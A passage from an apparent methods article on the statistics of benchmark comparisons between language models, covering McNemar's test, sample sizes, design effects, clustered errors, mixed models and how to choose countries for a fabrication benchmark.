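The gap comes entirely from the 62 prompts on which only B fabricates and the 35 on which only A does. It equals (62 − 35)/550, or 4.9 percentage points, which rounds to 5. If the models were equally good, each of these 97 discordant prompts would be equally likely to count against A or B. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far the actual split departs from an even one. Its statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum,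 which is 27²/97, or 7.5. This is above 3.84 (1.96 squared), the threshold for significance at the 5% level.

At fabrication rates of 2% and 3%, about 93 of the 2,700 prompts in the table would be discordant, almost as many as the 97 here. Comparing models that rarely fabricate requires a large benchmark because the researcher needs a similar number of discordant prompts, which turn up much less often.

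When few prompts are discordant, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a benchmark and model for Yiddish, does. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems. One method solves eight that the other does not, and the other solves one that the first does not. The chance that nine coin tosses split at least as unevenly as eight to one is 20/512, or 3.9%, so the difference is significant at the 5% level. The 11 problems on which the methods agree do not affect the result.

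Researchers commonly use this exact test below 25 discordant results and the approximate one above, as the robotics study *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does. Many also subtract 1 from the difference between the counts before squaring it, to make the approximation more cautious. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, the false-positive rate stayed within about one percentage point of 5% for all versions of the test. The exact and cautious versions had slightly less power, with a median of 76% compared with 79%.

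Planning is also easier with the share of prompts that are discordant, d. V equals d minus the squared gap, so for small gaps V is almost equal to d, and the minimum detectable difference is about 2.80 × √(d/n). *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in 12 languages, publishes this figure for its own test set of 322 items, using a 1% significance threshold, which changes the 2.80 to 3.42. Its five best fine-tuned systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of items, so the smallest detectable difference among them is 3.6 points, but the largest actual gap is 2.8 points. For a single language, with about 26 items, two systems that disagree on a quarter of the items would have to be 34 points apart for the difference to be detectable, so *PolyRoute* does not rank systems by language.

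McNemar's test requires the number of prompts on which the two models had different results, which can't be calculated from their published rates alone. Benchmarks can make the test possible by releasing each model's result for every prompt, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) does for all 19 of its models.

### How many leaderboard gaps are large enough

Kotawala's 40 comparisons come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Five small models had answered four sets of questions, giving ten pairs of models for each set. Kotawala calls a comparison unresolved if the set contains fewer questions than the paired formula requires for a gap of the observed size. By this standard, 11 of the 40 were unresolved:

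| Observed gap | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 |
| More than 15 points | 6 | 0 |

An unresolved gap can still be statistically significant, because significance requires 1.96 standard errors and resolution requires 2.80. One of the 11 was borderline. Of the 10,042 questions in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, only Gemma 7B got 295 right and only Llama 3 8B got 249 right, a gap of 0.46 percentage points. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049 and its exact version 0.054, so the gap is significant at the 5% level only in the first. By the formula, resolving this gap would take about 20,300 questions, twice as many as HellaSwag has.

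For a single pair, as Kotawala acknowledges, this measure adds no information beyond the p-value. It is also unstable when the observed gap is close to zero. In one comparison, the first model was right and the second wrong on 121 questions, the reverse was true on 120, and the formula gave a required sample size of 2.4 million questions. The measure is more useful for planning the next benchmark, where a researcher should choose a gap that would matter in practice rather than the gap an earlier test happened to show.

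The number of prompts needed depends on how correlated the two models' results are, as well as on the size of the gap. Kotawala also compared neighbours among the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, and four of the nine pairs were unresolved. One pair differed by 0.91 points and had a correlation of 0.90, so the formula required 4,628 questions. Another pair differed by about twice as much, 1.88 points, but the formula required 5,787 questions because the correlation was only 0.45. Closely related models, such as two versions of the same model, often have highly correlated results, which makes them easier to tell apart than their small gaps suggest.

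To check the formula, Kotawala took three pairs with gaps of 6 to 10 points and drew 1,000 random samples of the required size from each pair's real results. McNemar's test was significant in 80% to 83% of the samples, close to the intended 80%. The check was favourable because Kotawala already knew the rates and the correlation from the same data, while a researcher planning a new benchmark has to guess them.

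### A calculator error that halves the sample

Many sample-size calculators handle only unpaired comparisons. Multiplying the calculator's answer by 1 − r to adjust it for a paired comparison works well if that answer is the number of prompts per model. Kotawala shows that with some calculator outputs, this method gives only half the correct number.

In Kotawala's example, the two models have rates of 60% and 65% with a correlation of 0.3, and the paired formula gives 1,028 prompts. Kotawala reports that a formula in Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook, the program G*Power and the pwr package for R all give 736, which the shortcut reduces to 515. The Python library statsmodels gives 1,471, which the shortcut reduces to 1,030.

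Comparing two models on separate prompts takes about 1,470 prompts per model, not 736. The smaller number is roughly what is needed to compare one model with a fixed, known rate, where only one set of results varies. A calculator may give such a figure because it is set to a one-sample test instead of a two-sample test. Entering 20% and 25% is a quick way to check, since a two-sample test should give about 1,090 prompts per model.

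The mistake matters most for close comparisons. A study with 515 prompts instead of 1,028 would have about 51% power to detect a real five-point gap, so it would miss the gap almost half the time. Kotawala does not claim that any published study has made this mistake.

### Asking the same prompt several times

Because a model's answer to the same prompt can vary, a researcher can also reduce the error by collecting several answers to each prompt and averaging them. If each model gives K answers per prompt, Miller's formula for the variance of the paired difference is:

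V = ω² + (σA² + σB²)/K

The term ω² is the variance from the choice of prompts, which arises because A may tend to do better than B on some prompts and worse on others. The terms σA² and σB² are the variances of a single answer from each model to a given prompt, averaged over the prompts. Repeated answers to the same prompts reduce only these two terms, so the variance from the choice of prompts remains however many answers are collected.

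Miller gives an example with 198 questions in which ω² is 1/9 and the other two terms are 1/6 each. The minimum detectable difference is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. Even unlimited answers would not reduce it below 6.6 points. About 610 questions with one answer each would also reach 7.5 points, with fewer than a third as many responses as 198 questions with ten answers each.

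The example contains a small error. Miller assumes that each model's success rate is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions and that the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5. Under those assumptions, ω² is 1/12, not 1/9, and ten answers per question reduce the minimum detectable difference from 12.9 points to 6.8.

Miller's suggestion that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions is based on the same value of 1/9. The calculation gives 969 questions for detecting a three-point gap, but it also assumes that individual answers have no randomness, as when a researcher can read off the model's probability of giving the right answer. With yes-or-no verdicts, rates of 20% and 23%, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' verdicts, detecting the gap takes about 1,470 prompts.

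Collecting several answers to each question appears to help a great deal in practice. Wang found that the randomness of answers usually contributes more to the error of a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models typically has to reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and 8 points in a paired one. With pairing and many answers per problem, 2 to 4 points are enough. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the true gap must be about 1.4 times as large as these thresholds.

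The gain from repeats is probably smaller for a benchmark of facts at temperature zero, such as Hung's, where the models usually gave the same answer when asked twice. Even if every mismatch between repeated answers had changed the verdict and the correlation between models were 0.5, unlimited repeats would reduce the minimum detectable difference between Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3-0324 by only about 27%. Many of the mismatches were probably between two wrong numbers, which would leave the verdict unchanged.

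Lowering the temperature does not replace repeating each question, as Miller's earlier example showed, and it can also change the score itself. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. At normal temperature, it is wrong on a third of the questions on average. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so it is wrong only on the quarter of questions where its chance was below 1/2. The error rate falls from 33% to 25% even though the model is the same.

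Real results also suggest that a lower temperature does not make a comparison more precise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, Wang found about the same total error at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.2, more of that error came from the choice of questions, which repeating the same questions cannot reduce. Temperature zero makes sense if the researcher wants to know how models behave at that setting.

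### Why three wordings are not three facts

Hung's benchmark has 8,970 prompts but only 2,990 facts, each in three wordings. A model that gets the number of AI papers a country published wrong in one wording will probably get it wrong in the other two. The second and third wordings therefore add much less information than two new facts would.

The design effect, the factor by which such grouping multiplies the variance of an estimate, shows how much less. For groups of equal size it is:

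design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per fact and ρ is the correlation between results for prompts about the same fact. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. For Hung's benchmark, that number is 8,970 if ρ is 0 and 2,990 if ρ is 1.

Evidence from other benchmarks suggests that ρ can vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied GSM-Symbolic, which produces many versions of a school mathematics problem from one template. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance in a small model's success rates. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were 10 versions of each of 10 templates. With only 10 templates, standard 95%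 intervals, which treat the problems as independent, contained the true score only 51% of the time. The gap between the two standard deviations is partly due to the limited supply of templates, since 100 was a large share of the 250 available and made that score unusually stable. With an unlimited supply, the larger standard deviation would have been about 2.8 times the smaller one instead of 3.5 times.

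The correlation seems to be lower in MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in ten languages. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when treating all 2,500 questions as independent and 1.62 points after allowing for the grouping. This implies a ρ of about 0.28. The 8,970 prompts would be equivalent to about 5,700 independent ones if Hung's wordings were as correlated as the languages in MGSM, or about 3,600 if they were as correlated as the versions in GSM-Symbolic.

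Even a low correlation between responses to the same prompt matters when each prompt has many responses. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation was only 0.17, but with about 25 responses per prompt the design effect was 5.15. The responses gave about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the published confidence intervals were too narrow by a factor of about 2.3.

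Asking a judge to rate the same response repeatedly has the same problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of a VerifyBench item by the same model provided only as much information as one to two independent ratings.

A researcher who already has the results can calculate the standard error of the gap without estimating ρ. For each fact, the researcher can average each model's results over the three wordings and subtract one model's average from the other's. The standard error is the standard deviation of these 2,990 differences divided by √2,990. The same method works for repeated answers. McNemar's test needs one yes-or-no result per model and fact, so it does not apply to these averages, and running it on all 8,970 prompts would overstate the evidence.

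If the correlation between Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3-0324 is 0.5, the minimum detectable difference is about 1.4 points when all 8,970 prompts are independent and 2.5 points when the extra wordings add no information. The observed gap is 6.1 points. Even without any benefit from pairing, that is 4.9 standard errors with 2,990 facts. The choice of facts is therefore unlikely to explain Mistral's lead, unless grouping by country increases the error considerably.

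Different wordings are still worth having, because a result that holds for all three is less likely to depend on one particular phrasing.

### Low fabrication rates and small sets of prompts

The formulas so far assume that the observed rate follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when fabrications are rare or prompts are few. If a model fabricates on 2 of 100 prompts, the usual 95% interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, although a rate cannot be negative. If it fabricates on none of them, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if the true rate were known to be zero.

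Bowyer and colleagues tested several kinds of interval on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions, with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They are less reliable when the true rate is low. If it is 2%, the usual interval from 100 prompts contains it only about 87% of the time, mainly because 13% of such samples include no fabrications.

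Three other methods give sensible intervals:

| Method | 0 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (bell curve) | 0% to 0% | −0.7% to 4.7% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 3.6% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| Bayesian | 0% to 3.6% | 0.6% to 7.0% |

The Wilson interval includes every rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from the rate being tested instead of the observed one. The exact interval includes every rate that a test based on exact probabilities would not reject. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is often wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of the distribution obtained by treating all rates between 0% and 100% as equally likely and then updating on the data. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval, and standard software can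 calculate both.

They decline to name a number of questions above which the usual interval becomes safe. For fabrication rates, the number of fabrications is a better guide than the number of prompts. With one, two or three fabrications, the lower end of the usual interval falls below zero on all but the tiniest benchmarks, whether there are 100 prompts or 10,000.

A score of zero is especially easy to misread, because the model may still fabricate on other prompts. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no fabrications in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. The limit is 9.5% after 30 prompts with no fabrications, 3.0% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that a model fabricates less than 1% of the time takes 299 prompts with no fabrications. The limits in the table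 are slightly higher because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

These limits also require independent prompts, so three wordings each of 100 facts do not count as 300 prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a published safety result in which a model failed on 4 of 328 prompts, for an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The model answered each prompt five times, so this interval applies to the share of prompts that led to at least one failure. The developer did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were failures, although that share is closer to what users experience.

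When two models both fabricate rarely, the difference between them can be significant at the 5% level only if there are at least six discordant prompts, meaning prompts on which one model fabricates and the other doesn't. If there are exactly six, the same model must fabricate on all of them. Two equally reliable models would produce a result that one-sided 3.1% of the time with six discordant prompts, but 6.3% of the time with five. So if model A never fabricates, model B has to fabricate on at least six prompts, however many are tested.

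For small comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, which gives the probability that one model's rate is higher than the other's. Suppose model A fabricates on none of 100 prompts and model B on three. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated, the probability that B has the higher true rate is 94%. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 25%. These numbers measure different things, but neither result meets the usual standard for a difference, because the p-value is above 5% and the Bayesian 95% interval for the gap includes zero.

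The method has a paired version, which estimates the correlation between the models along with their rates. In simulations with small sets of questions, it was much more reliable than the bell-curve formula. Before seeing any data, both versions assume that a rate of 80% is as likely as one of 2%. When true rates are low, this makes the intervals somewhat wider than necessary, but the effect fades quickly as prompts are added.

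## How many countries are needed, and which

A benchmark on country statistics needs enough countries as well as enough prompts. Spreading 1,000 prompts across 100 countries usually reveals more about the rest of the world than spreading them across ten.

### Why prompts about one country are not independent

A model that has learned little about a country will probably get many of that country's statistics wrong, and one misconception can cause several wrong answers. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) found this pattern in law. Alrajeh asked three models which article of a data protection law covers a given matter, using the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. Of the 90 fabricated citations, 82 concerned the Saudi law, and many repeated the same few articles. The models wrongly cited Article 13 twelve times and Article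 7 ten times, so further questions about the Saudi law gave partly redundant information.

The clustered standard error allows for this. To calculate it for the gap between two models, a researcher takes the difference between the models' scores on each prompt and then:

1. subtracts the average gap from each difference,
2. adds up the results within each country,
3. squares the country totals and adds the squares together,
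4. takes the square root and divides it by the number of prompts.

In symbols, if d is the difference on one prompt, d̄ is the average gap and n is the number of prompts, Miller's formula is:

SE = √(Σ over countries of (Σ over prompts in the country of (d − d̄))²) / n

When results within a country are unrelated, positive and negative values mostly cancel, so the country totals stay small. The totals and the standard error are both larger when the values within a country tend to have the same sign.

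The correction can be large. The table gives Miller's standard errors for the scores of Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension with several questions about each passage, and MGSM is the multilingual mathematics test. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Design effect |
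|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1.2 |

DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,030 independent ones.

These figures apply to a single model's score. When two models answer the same prompts, a country that is equally hard for both raises both fabrication rates and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Clustering affects the gap only to the extent that the gap varies between countries.

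Kotawala measured the effect of clustering on comparisons between adjacently ranked models among the ten best on MMLU-Pro, using its 14 subjects as clusters. The median correlation between paired differences within a subject was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, even that nearly doubles the variance. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the correlation was 0.036, which multiplied the variance by 31.5 (the design effect). Detecting their 6.6-point gap seemed to require only 432 questions, but correcting for clustering raised this to 13,621, more than the 12,032 in MMLU-Pro. Across all nine pairs, the correction raised the number of unresolved comparisons from four to six.

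The number of unresolved pairs depends on how the questions are clustered. When Kotawala assigned questions to 14 groups at random, four pairs were unresolved, the same number as without any correction. Splitting each subject in half left five unresolved pairs, and grouping questions into four bands of difficulty left nine. The best cluster is the unit that a new version of the benchmark would replace as a whole, such as a subject or a country. Difficulty bands are not such a unit, especially because Kotawala defined them by the models' own scores, so the count of nine is weak evidence.

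### The formula for countries and prompts

Gap variation is the standard deviation, across countries, of the true gap between two models. Hung's results suggest it is not zero. Mistral Large 3's rate of correct answers was 18.7 percentage points higher than Llama 4 Maverick's for the Global North and 28.6 points higher for the Global South. Its lead over DeepSeek-V3-0324 was 4.6 points for the North and 7.3 for the South.

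If a researcher draws countries at random and asks the same number of prompts about each, the variance of the average gap is:

variance = gap variation² / countries + within-country variance / (countries × prompts per country)

The within-country variance is how much the paired difference varies across prompts about the same country. The formula assumes each prompt asks about a different fact, since extra wordings of one fact add less information.

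Suppose the gap between two models' fabrication rates has a standard deviation of 10 points (0.10) across countries, and the within-country variance is 0.17. That is about the within-country variance for models with fabrication rates of 20% and 25% whose results have a correlation of 0.5. With 30 countries and 20 prompts per country, the variance of the average gap is 0.01/30 + 0.17/600, or 0.00062. The standard error is therefore 2.5 points, and multiplying it by 2.80 gives a minimum detectable difference of 7.0 points at 5% significance and 80% power. A researcher who treated the 600 prompts as independent would calculate 4.8 points.

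| Countries | 20 prompts each | 40 prompts each | Unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 points | 10.6 points | 8.9 points |
| 30 | 7.0 points | 6.1 points | 5.1 points |
| 60 | 4.9 points | 4.3 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 3.8 points | 3.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 195 | 2.7 points | 2.4 points | 2.0 points |

Starting from 30 countries with 20 prompts each, doubling the prompts per country lowers the minimum detectable difference to 6.1 points, while doubling the number of countries lowers it to 4.9. Both options take 1,200 prompts. With 30 countries, adding prompts cannot lower the minimum detectable difference below about 5.1 points, because more prompts reduce only the second term of the formula.

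Adding countries has less of an advantage over adding prompts if the gap is more uniform across countries. With a gap variation of 5 points, the smallest gap the same starting design can detect is 5.4 points. Doubling the prompts lowers this to 4.2 points, and doubling the countries lowers it to 3.8. The cheapest design also depends on the cost of adding a country.

A researcher can estimate gap variation from a pilot, but the standard deviation of the observed country gaps is too high, because it includes the noise from having few prompts per country. With 20 prompts per country and a within-country variance of 0.17, the observed gaps would have a standard deviation of 9.2 points even if the true gap were the same everywhere. Subtracting the noise corrects this:

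gap variation² = variance of observed country gaps − within-country variance / prompts per country

Kotawala's figures imply that the gap between two models varies across MMLU-Pro subjects by about 9 points for the models ranked fourth and fifth, 4 points for fifth and sixth, and 1 point for eighth and ninth. The 10 points in the example are therefore somewhat high for subjects, though the gap could vary more across countries.

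These figures also show a limit of using the design effect for planning. It suggests that about 13,600 questions would be enough to detect the gap between the fourth and fifth models, but only if the questions came from about 16 subjects. With MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, the minimum detectable difference for this pair stays above the observed gap of 6.6 points, because it cannot fall below about 6.9 however many questions are added.

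The formula supports Mistral Large 3's lead over DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hung's benchmark. The analysis by country covers 177 countries. If the gap between the two models varies by 10 points across countries and each country has equal weight, the 6.1-point lead is 5.3 standard errors. The number of facts per country is very unequal, which raises the error, but the lead would still be 3.9 standard errors if the 177 countries were equivalent to only 60 equally weighted ones.

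### The terms of a mixed model

A mixed model can estimate all of these sources of variation at once. It is a regression with two kinds of terms. Fixed effects are separate values for each category of interest, such as each language model. Random effects treat categories such as countries as draws from a larger population, and the regression estimates how much they vary. For a benchmark in which several models answer several wordings of each fact, a suitable specification is:

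score = average + model + country + fact + country-by-model + fact-by-model + remainder

| Random effect | What it represents | Standard error of the model gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| Country | How hard a country is for every model | Little changed if the fact term is present |
| Fact | How hard a fact is for every model | Too large |
| Country-by-model | A model's particular strength or weakness on a country | Too small for claims about other countries |
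| Fact-by-model | A model's tendency to do equally well or badly on all wordings of a fact | Too small |

Subtracting one model's score from another's removes the country and fact terms, because they are the same for both models. Without a fact term, the regression counts differences in difficulty between facts as random noise and loses the benefit of pairing.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six small models using their answers to 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subjects. A mixed-effects model with a subject term but no question term gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the gap between two models. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a simple paired comparison. Leaving the term out lost as much precision as discarding about 31% of the questions. The estimated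 variance between questions within a subject was 0.057, over five times the 0.011 between subjects.

The country-by-model term does not cancel when a researcher subtracts model B's score from model A's. The gap variation is the standard deviation, across countries, of the difference between the two models' country-by-model effects. If the two models' effects are unrelated and each set has a standard deviation of 7.1 points, the gap variation is √2 × 7.1, or 10 points. A regression without the country-by-model term assumes that the true gap is the same in every country, so its standard error shrinks toward zero as prompts accumulate, even if they all concern the same five countries.

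The specification in Mandujano Reyes has no such term for subjects. The standard error of 1.30 points therefore applies to claims about new questions from the same 14 subjects. If the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 5 points across subjects, the standard error for claims about other subjects would be about 1.9 points.

In lme4, a widely used R package, the full specification is `score ~ model + (1|country) + (1|fact) + (1|country:model) + (1|fact:model)`, with a unique label for each fact. If each fact has one wording and each prompt gets one answer, the last term can't be distinguished from the residual variation, so the researcher should drop it.

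The software sometimes estimates a variance as exactly zero, which makes clustered data look independent. This happened in an early simulation by Mandujano Reyes, who then calculated the clustered standard error directly from the data. In the final version, with 250 clusters, the clustered standard error was 1.4 to 2.1 times the usual one. Comparing the two methods is a good check on any mixed model.

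### What Hung's regression leaves out

Hung modeled the odds of a fabrication with a mixed logistic regression. It has fixed effects for region, model, year and theme, and a random effect only for country. Each fact received 12 responses, across four models and three wordings, but the regression has no term linking responses to the same fact.

When comparing models, leaving out the fact term makes the standard errors too large. In a logistic regression, it also pulls the odds ratios toward 1, so differences between models look smaller. Leaving out the fact-by-model term makes the standard errors too small, because the regression treats three wordings of the same fact as independent evidence. Leaving out the country-by-model term also makes them too small for claims about other countries. Together, these omissions could make the standard errors too large or too small, but they are unlikely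 to change the order of four models that are at least six points apart.

The statistical model has no term for individual facts, so its standard errors for years and themes are too small. Each fact belongs to one year and one theme, and treating its 12 responses as independent overstates the evidence. Comparisons between regions are less affected, because region is a property of the country and the country term accounts for most of the relevant variation. The main doubts about the regional result are still the mix of indicators and the 10% tolerance.

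Omitting the country-by-model term matters most for Hung's comparison of Western and Chinese models. Hung estimates that the difference in fabrication between the Global North and South is 2.07 points smaller for the Western models (p = 0.076). This estimate compares the gap between models across two groups of countries, so variation in that gap from country to country directly increases the estimate's error. Including the term would weaken a result that was already not significant.

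Hung's published numbers do not entirely fit this specification. The regression gives Llama 4 Maverick 2.40 times DeepSeek's odds of fabrication, but the fabrication rates of 85.1% and 67.3% imply about 2.8 times. Since all four models answered the same prompts, adjusting for region, year and theme should not have brought the ratio closer to 1. The standard error for the security theme is also several times larger than this kind of regression normally gives for so many responses. Hung may have excluded some responses or used another correction for clustering, so it is hard to tell how much the missing terms affected the published p-values.

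### Statistics with few countries

Social scientists have studied the same problem in international surveys, which often have thousands of respondents per country. Bryan and Jenkins note in *Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects* that these datasets typically cover about 30 countries at most. They argue that researchers can reliably estimate individual-level effects from such data, but not country-level effects.

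With few countries, the usual methods tend to underestimate how much countries vary, which makes standard errors too small and confidence intervals too narrow. In *How Many Countries for Multilevel Modeling?*, Stegmueller (2013) simulated data from 5 to 30 countries with 500 people in each. In the worst case, 95% confidence intervals for the effect of a country-level characteristic contained the true effect only about 77% of the time. Stegmueller urged caution with fewer than 10 or 15 countries and recommended Bayesian methods.

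Two corrections solve most of the problem without Bayesian methods. The first is to fit the mixed model by restricted maximum likelihood, which largely removes the downward bias in the estimated variance between countries. This resembles dividing by n − 1 instead of n in a sample variance. The second is to replace the normal distribution with a t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the estimated variance. Its degrees of freedom are the number of countries, minus the number of country-level characteristics in the regression, minus 1. With ten countries and one characteristic, the threshold for significance rises from 1.96 to 2.31 standard errors. In Stegmueller's set-up, the two corrections bring the confidence intervals very close to 95% coverage, even with five countries.

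Bryan and Jenkins are more pessimistic about logistic regressions such as Hung's, for which they found no convenient correction. Similar adjustments work in simple simulations with yes-or-no outcomes and hundreds of responses per country, but a benchmark with 20 prompts per country has far less data per country. The textbook minimums Bryan and Jenkins found range from 10 to 50 groups. One rule they cite is 10 groups for estimating average effects, 30 for estimating variances and 50 for accurate standard errors.

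Of the approaches Bryan and Jenkins discuss, a two-step method is the easiest to adapt to a benchmark. The researcher calculates the gap between two models in each country, then treats those gaps as the data. The standard error of the mean gap is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the square root of the number of countries, and the t-distribution has one fewer degree of freedom than there are countries. If every country has the same number of prompts, this standard error accounts for both the variation in the gap between countries and the noise within them.

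Using the t-distribution makes little difference with many countries but a larger one with few. With 20 prompts per country, a gap variation of 10 points and a within-country variance of 0.17, it raises the minimum detectable difference from 7.0 to 7.2 points for 30 countries, from 12.0 to 13.5 points for ten, and from about 17 to 23 points for five.

With two countries, a general conclusion is practically impossible. Alrajeh reports these fabrication rates for the two models with the most responses:

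| Model | EU law | Saudi law |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B (NVIDIA) | 2% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 8% | 38% |

Nemotron's rate is 6 points lower for the EU law and 15 points higher for the Saudi law, an average of 4.5 points higher. A researcher generalizing to other laws would have only these two gaps as data, so the average would have to be 12.7 standard errors from zero to be significant. The 95% confidence interval would extend 133 points on either side of the average, making the interval wider than the full range of possible gaps.

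Alrajeh provides strong evidence that the models did worse on this Saudi law than on the GDPR. The difference was large for all three models, in both Arabic and English. Alrajeh attributes it to how much text about each law was in the models' training data. This is plausible, but the Saudi law is also newer and leaves many details to separate regulations, and two laws are too few to separate these explanations.

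In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) covered far more countries. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to write articles presenting false claims as true, inserting details from 195 countries into the same 440 templates. This measures willingness to write falsehoods on request, not fabrication, but the design is useful for studying both. Because every country had the same templates, differences between countries could not come from a different mix of questions, as they could in Hung's benchmark. For English prompts, the model fulfilled from about 65% of requests for Australia to 83% for Eswatini.

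Fabrication rates were higher for countries with a lower Human Development Index, the UN's measure of income, health and education. The correlation was −0.355, with a p-value of about 0.0000005. With only 25 countries, the same correlation would have had a p-value of about 0.08, and using more templates could not have made up for having fewer countries.

Khan and colleagues ran only this model on all the countries, leaving out GPT-4o because of cost. Their data therefore show how one model's rate varies by country, but not how the gap between two models varies. In a smaller test on eight countries and regions, both models were most cautious about the United States, and the contrast with the other places was stronger for Llama. This is some evidence that the gap varies by country for this behaviour too.

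### Whether covering every country removes the error

The world has only about 195 countries, so a benchmark could include all of them. Whether this removes the error from the choice of countries depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

On one view, testing every country removes the uncertainty that comes from the choice of countries. If the claim is about the average gap across today's countries and the benchmark includes them all, the result doesn't have to generalize to any others. Kotawala argues similarly that the gap on exactly the prompts tested is a fixed quantity, so a test is needed only for claims about a larger population of prompts. Survey statisticians apply the same reasoning to partial coverage by multiplying the first term of the formula by 1 − (countries tested / all countries). With 20 prompts per country, this lowers the minimum detectable difference only from 7.0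 to 6.7 points when 30 of 195 countries are tested. When all 195 are tested, the first term disappears and the minimum detectable difference falls from 2.7 to 1.8 points.

On the other view, the countries that exist are a sample of those that could have existed. Miller already treats questions as drawn from an unlimited population, and a researcher can treat countries the same way. This makes sense for claims about a general pattern, such as that models fabricate more about poorer countries. Even if fabrication had nothing to do with wealth, the true rates could differ between rich and poor countries by coincidence, and including every country would not rule that out. However, this approach assumes that countries are "exchangeable", meaning that their unexplained differences come from a common process. Bryan and Jenkins call this a strong assumption that may be unrealistic.

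The first view is better for choosing a model to use on today's countries, and the second for explaining why results differ or predicting how they will change. Even when a study covers every country, the facts about each one are still a sample, so the second term of the formula remains.

Full coverage is also rare in practice. In Hung's benchmark, 12 of the 18 indicators cover 80 countries or fewer.

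### Choosing countries when data are missing

A researcher who cannot include every country can divide the list into groups, called strata, and draw countries at random from each. Strata might combine region and income, so that the sample includes both rich and poor countries in Asia, for example.

Strata also make the comparison more precise if the model gap differs between them. Suppose two strata of equal size have average gaps 12 points apart and a gap variation of 8 points within each. The gap variation across all countries is then 10 points. With 30 countries drawn without strata, the minimum detectable difference cannot fall below 5.1 points. With 15 countries drawn from each stratum, the limit is 4.1 points, because the sample always contains the two strata in their true proportions.

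The countries available for sampling are often those that publish statistics. Hung kept an indicator if it had verified values for at least ten countries in at least one year. Six of the 18 indicators cover more than 100 countries, and a benchmark limited to these would compare countries on much more similar questions. But the six belong to only three of Hung's eight themes, so it would no longer measure what models know about safety, security, fairness, ethics or accountability. A reasonable compromise is to use these six for the worldwide comparison and report the others separately, naming the countries they cover.

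Weighting can correct for strata with too few countries. If low-income countries make up a third of the world's countries but a tenth of the sample, the researcher can give their average a weight of one third. This assumes that low-income countries with data resemble those without, which may be false because a country that publishes few statistics probably also appears less in training text. If no country in a stratum has data, weighting cannot help, and the result does not apply to that stratum.

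Another option is to ask questions that do not require national statistics. The templates used by Khan and colleagues work for almost any country because the claims are false nearly everywhere. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the resulting prompts and found only two that could be true. A fabrication benchmark could similarly ask about invented laws or agencies in every country. This would measure whether models make things up about a country but not whether they know its real statistics.

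### Equal weights or population weights

An overall fabrication rate gives some countries more weight than others, even if the researcher has not chosen weights. In Hung's benchmark, each response counts equally, so countries with more data count for more. A country with every indicator in every available year would contribute 60 facts, while a country that appears only in the World Bank's index of digital government would contribute only one.

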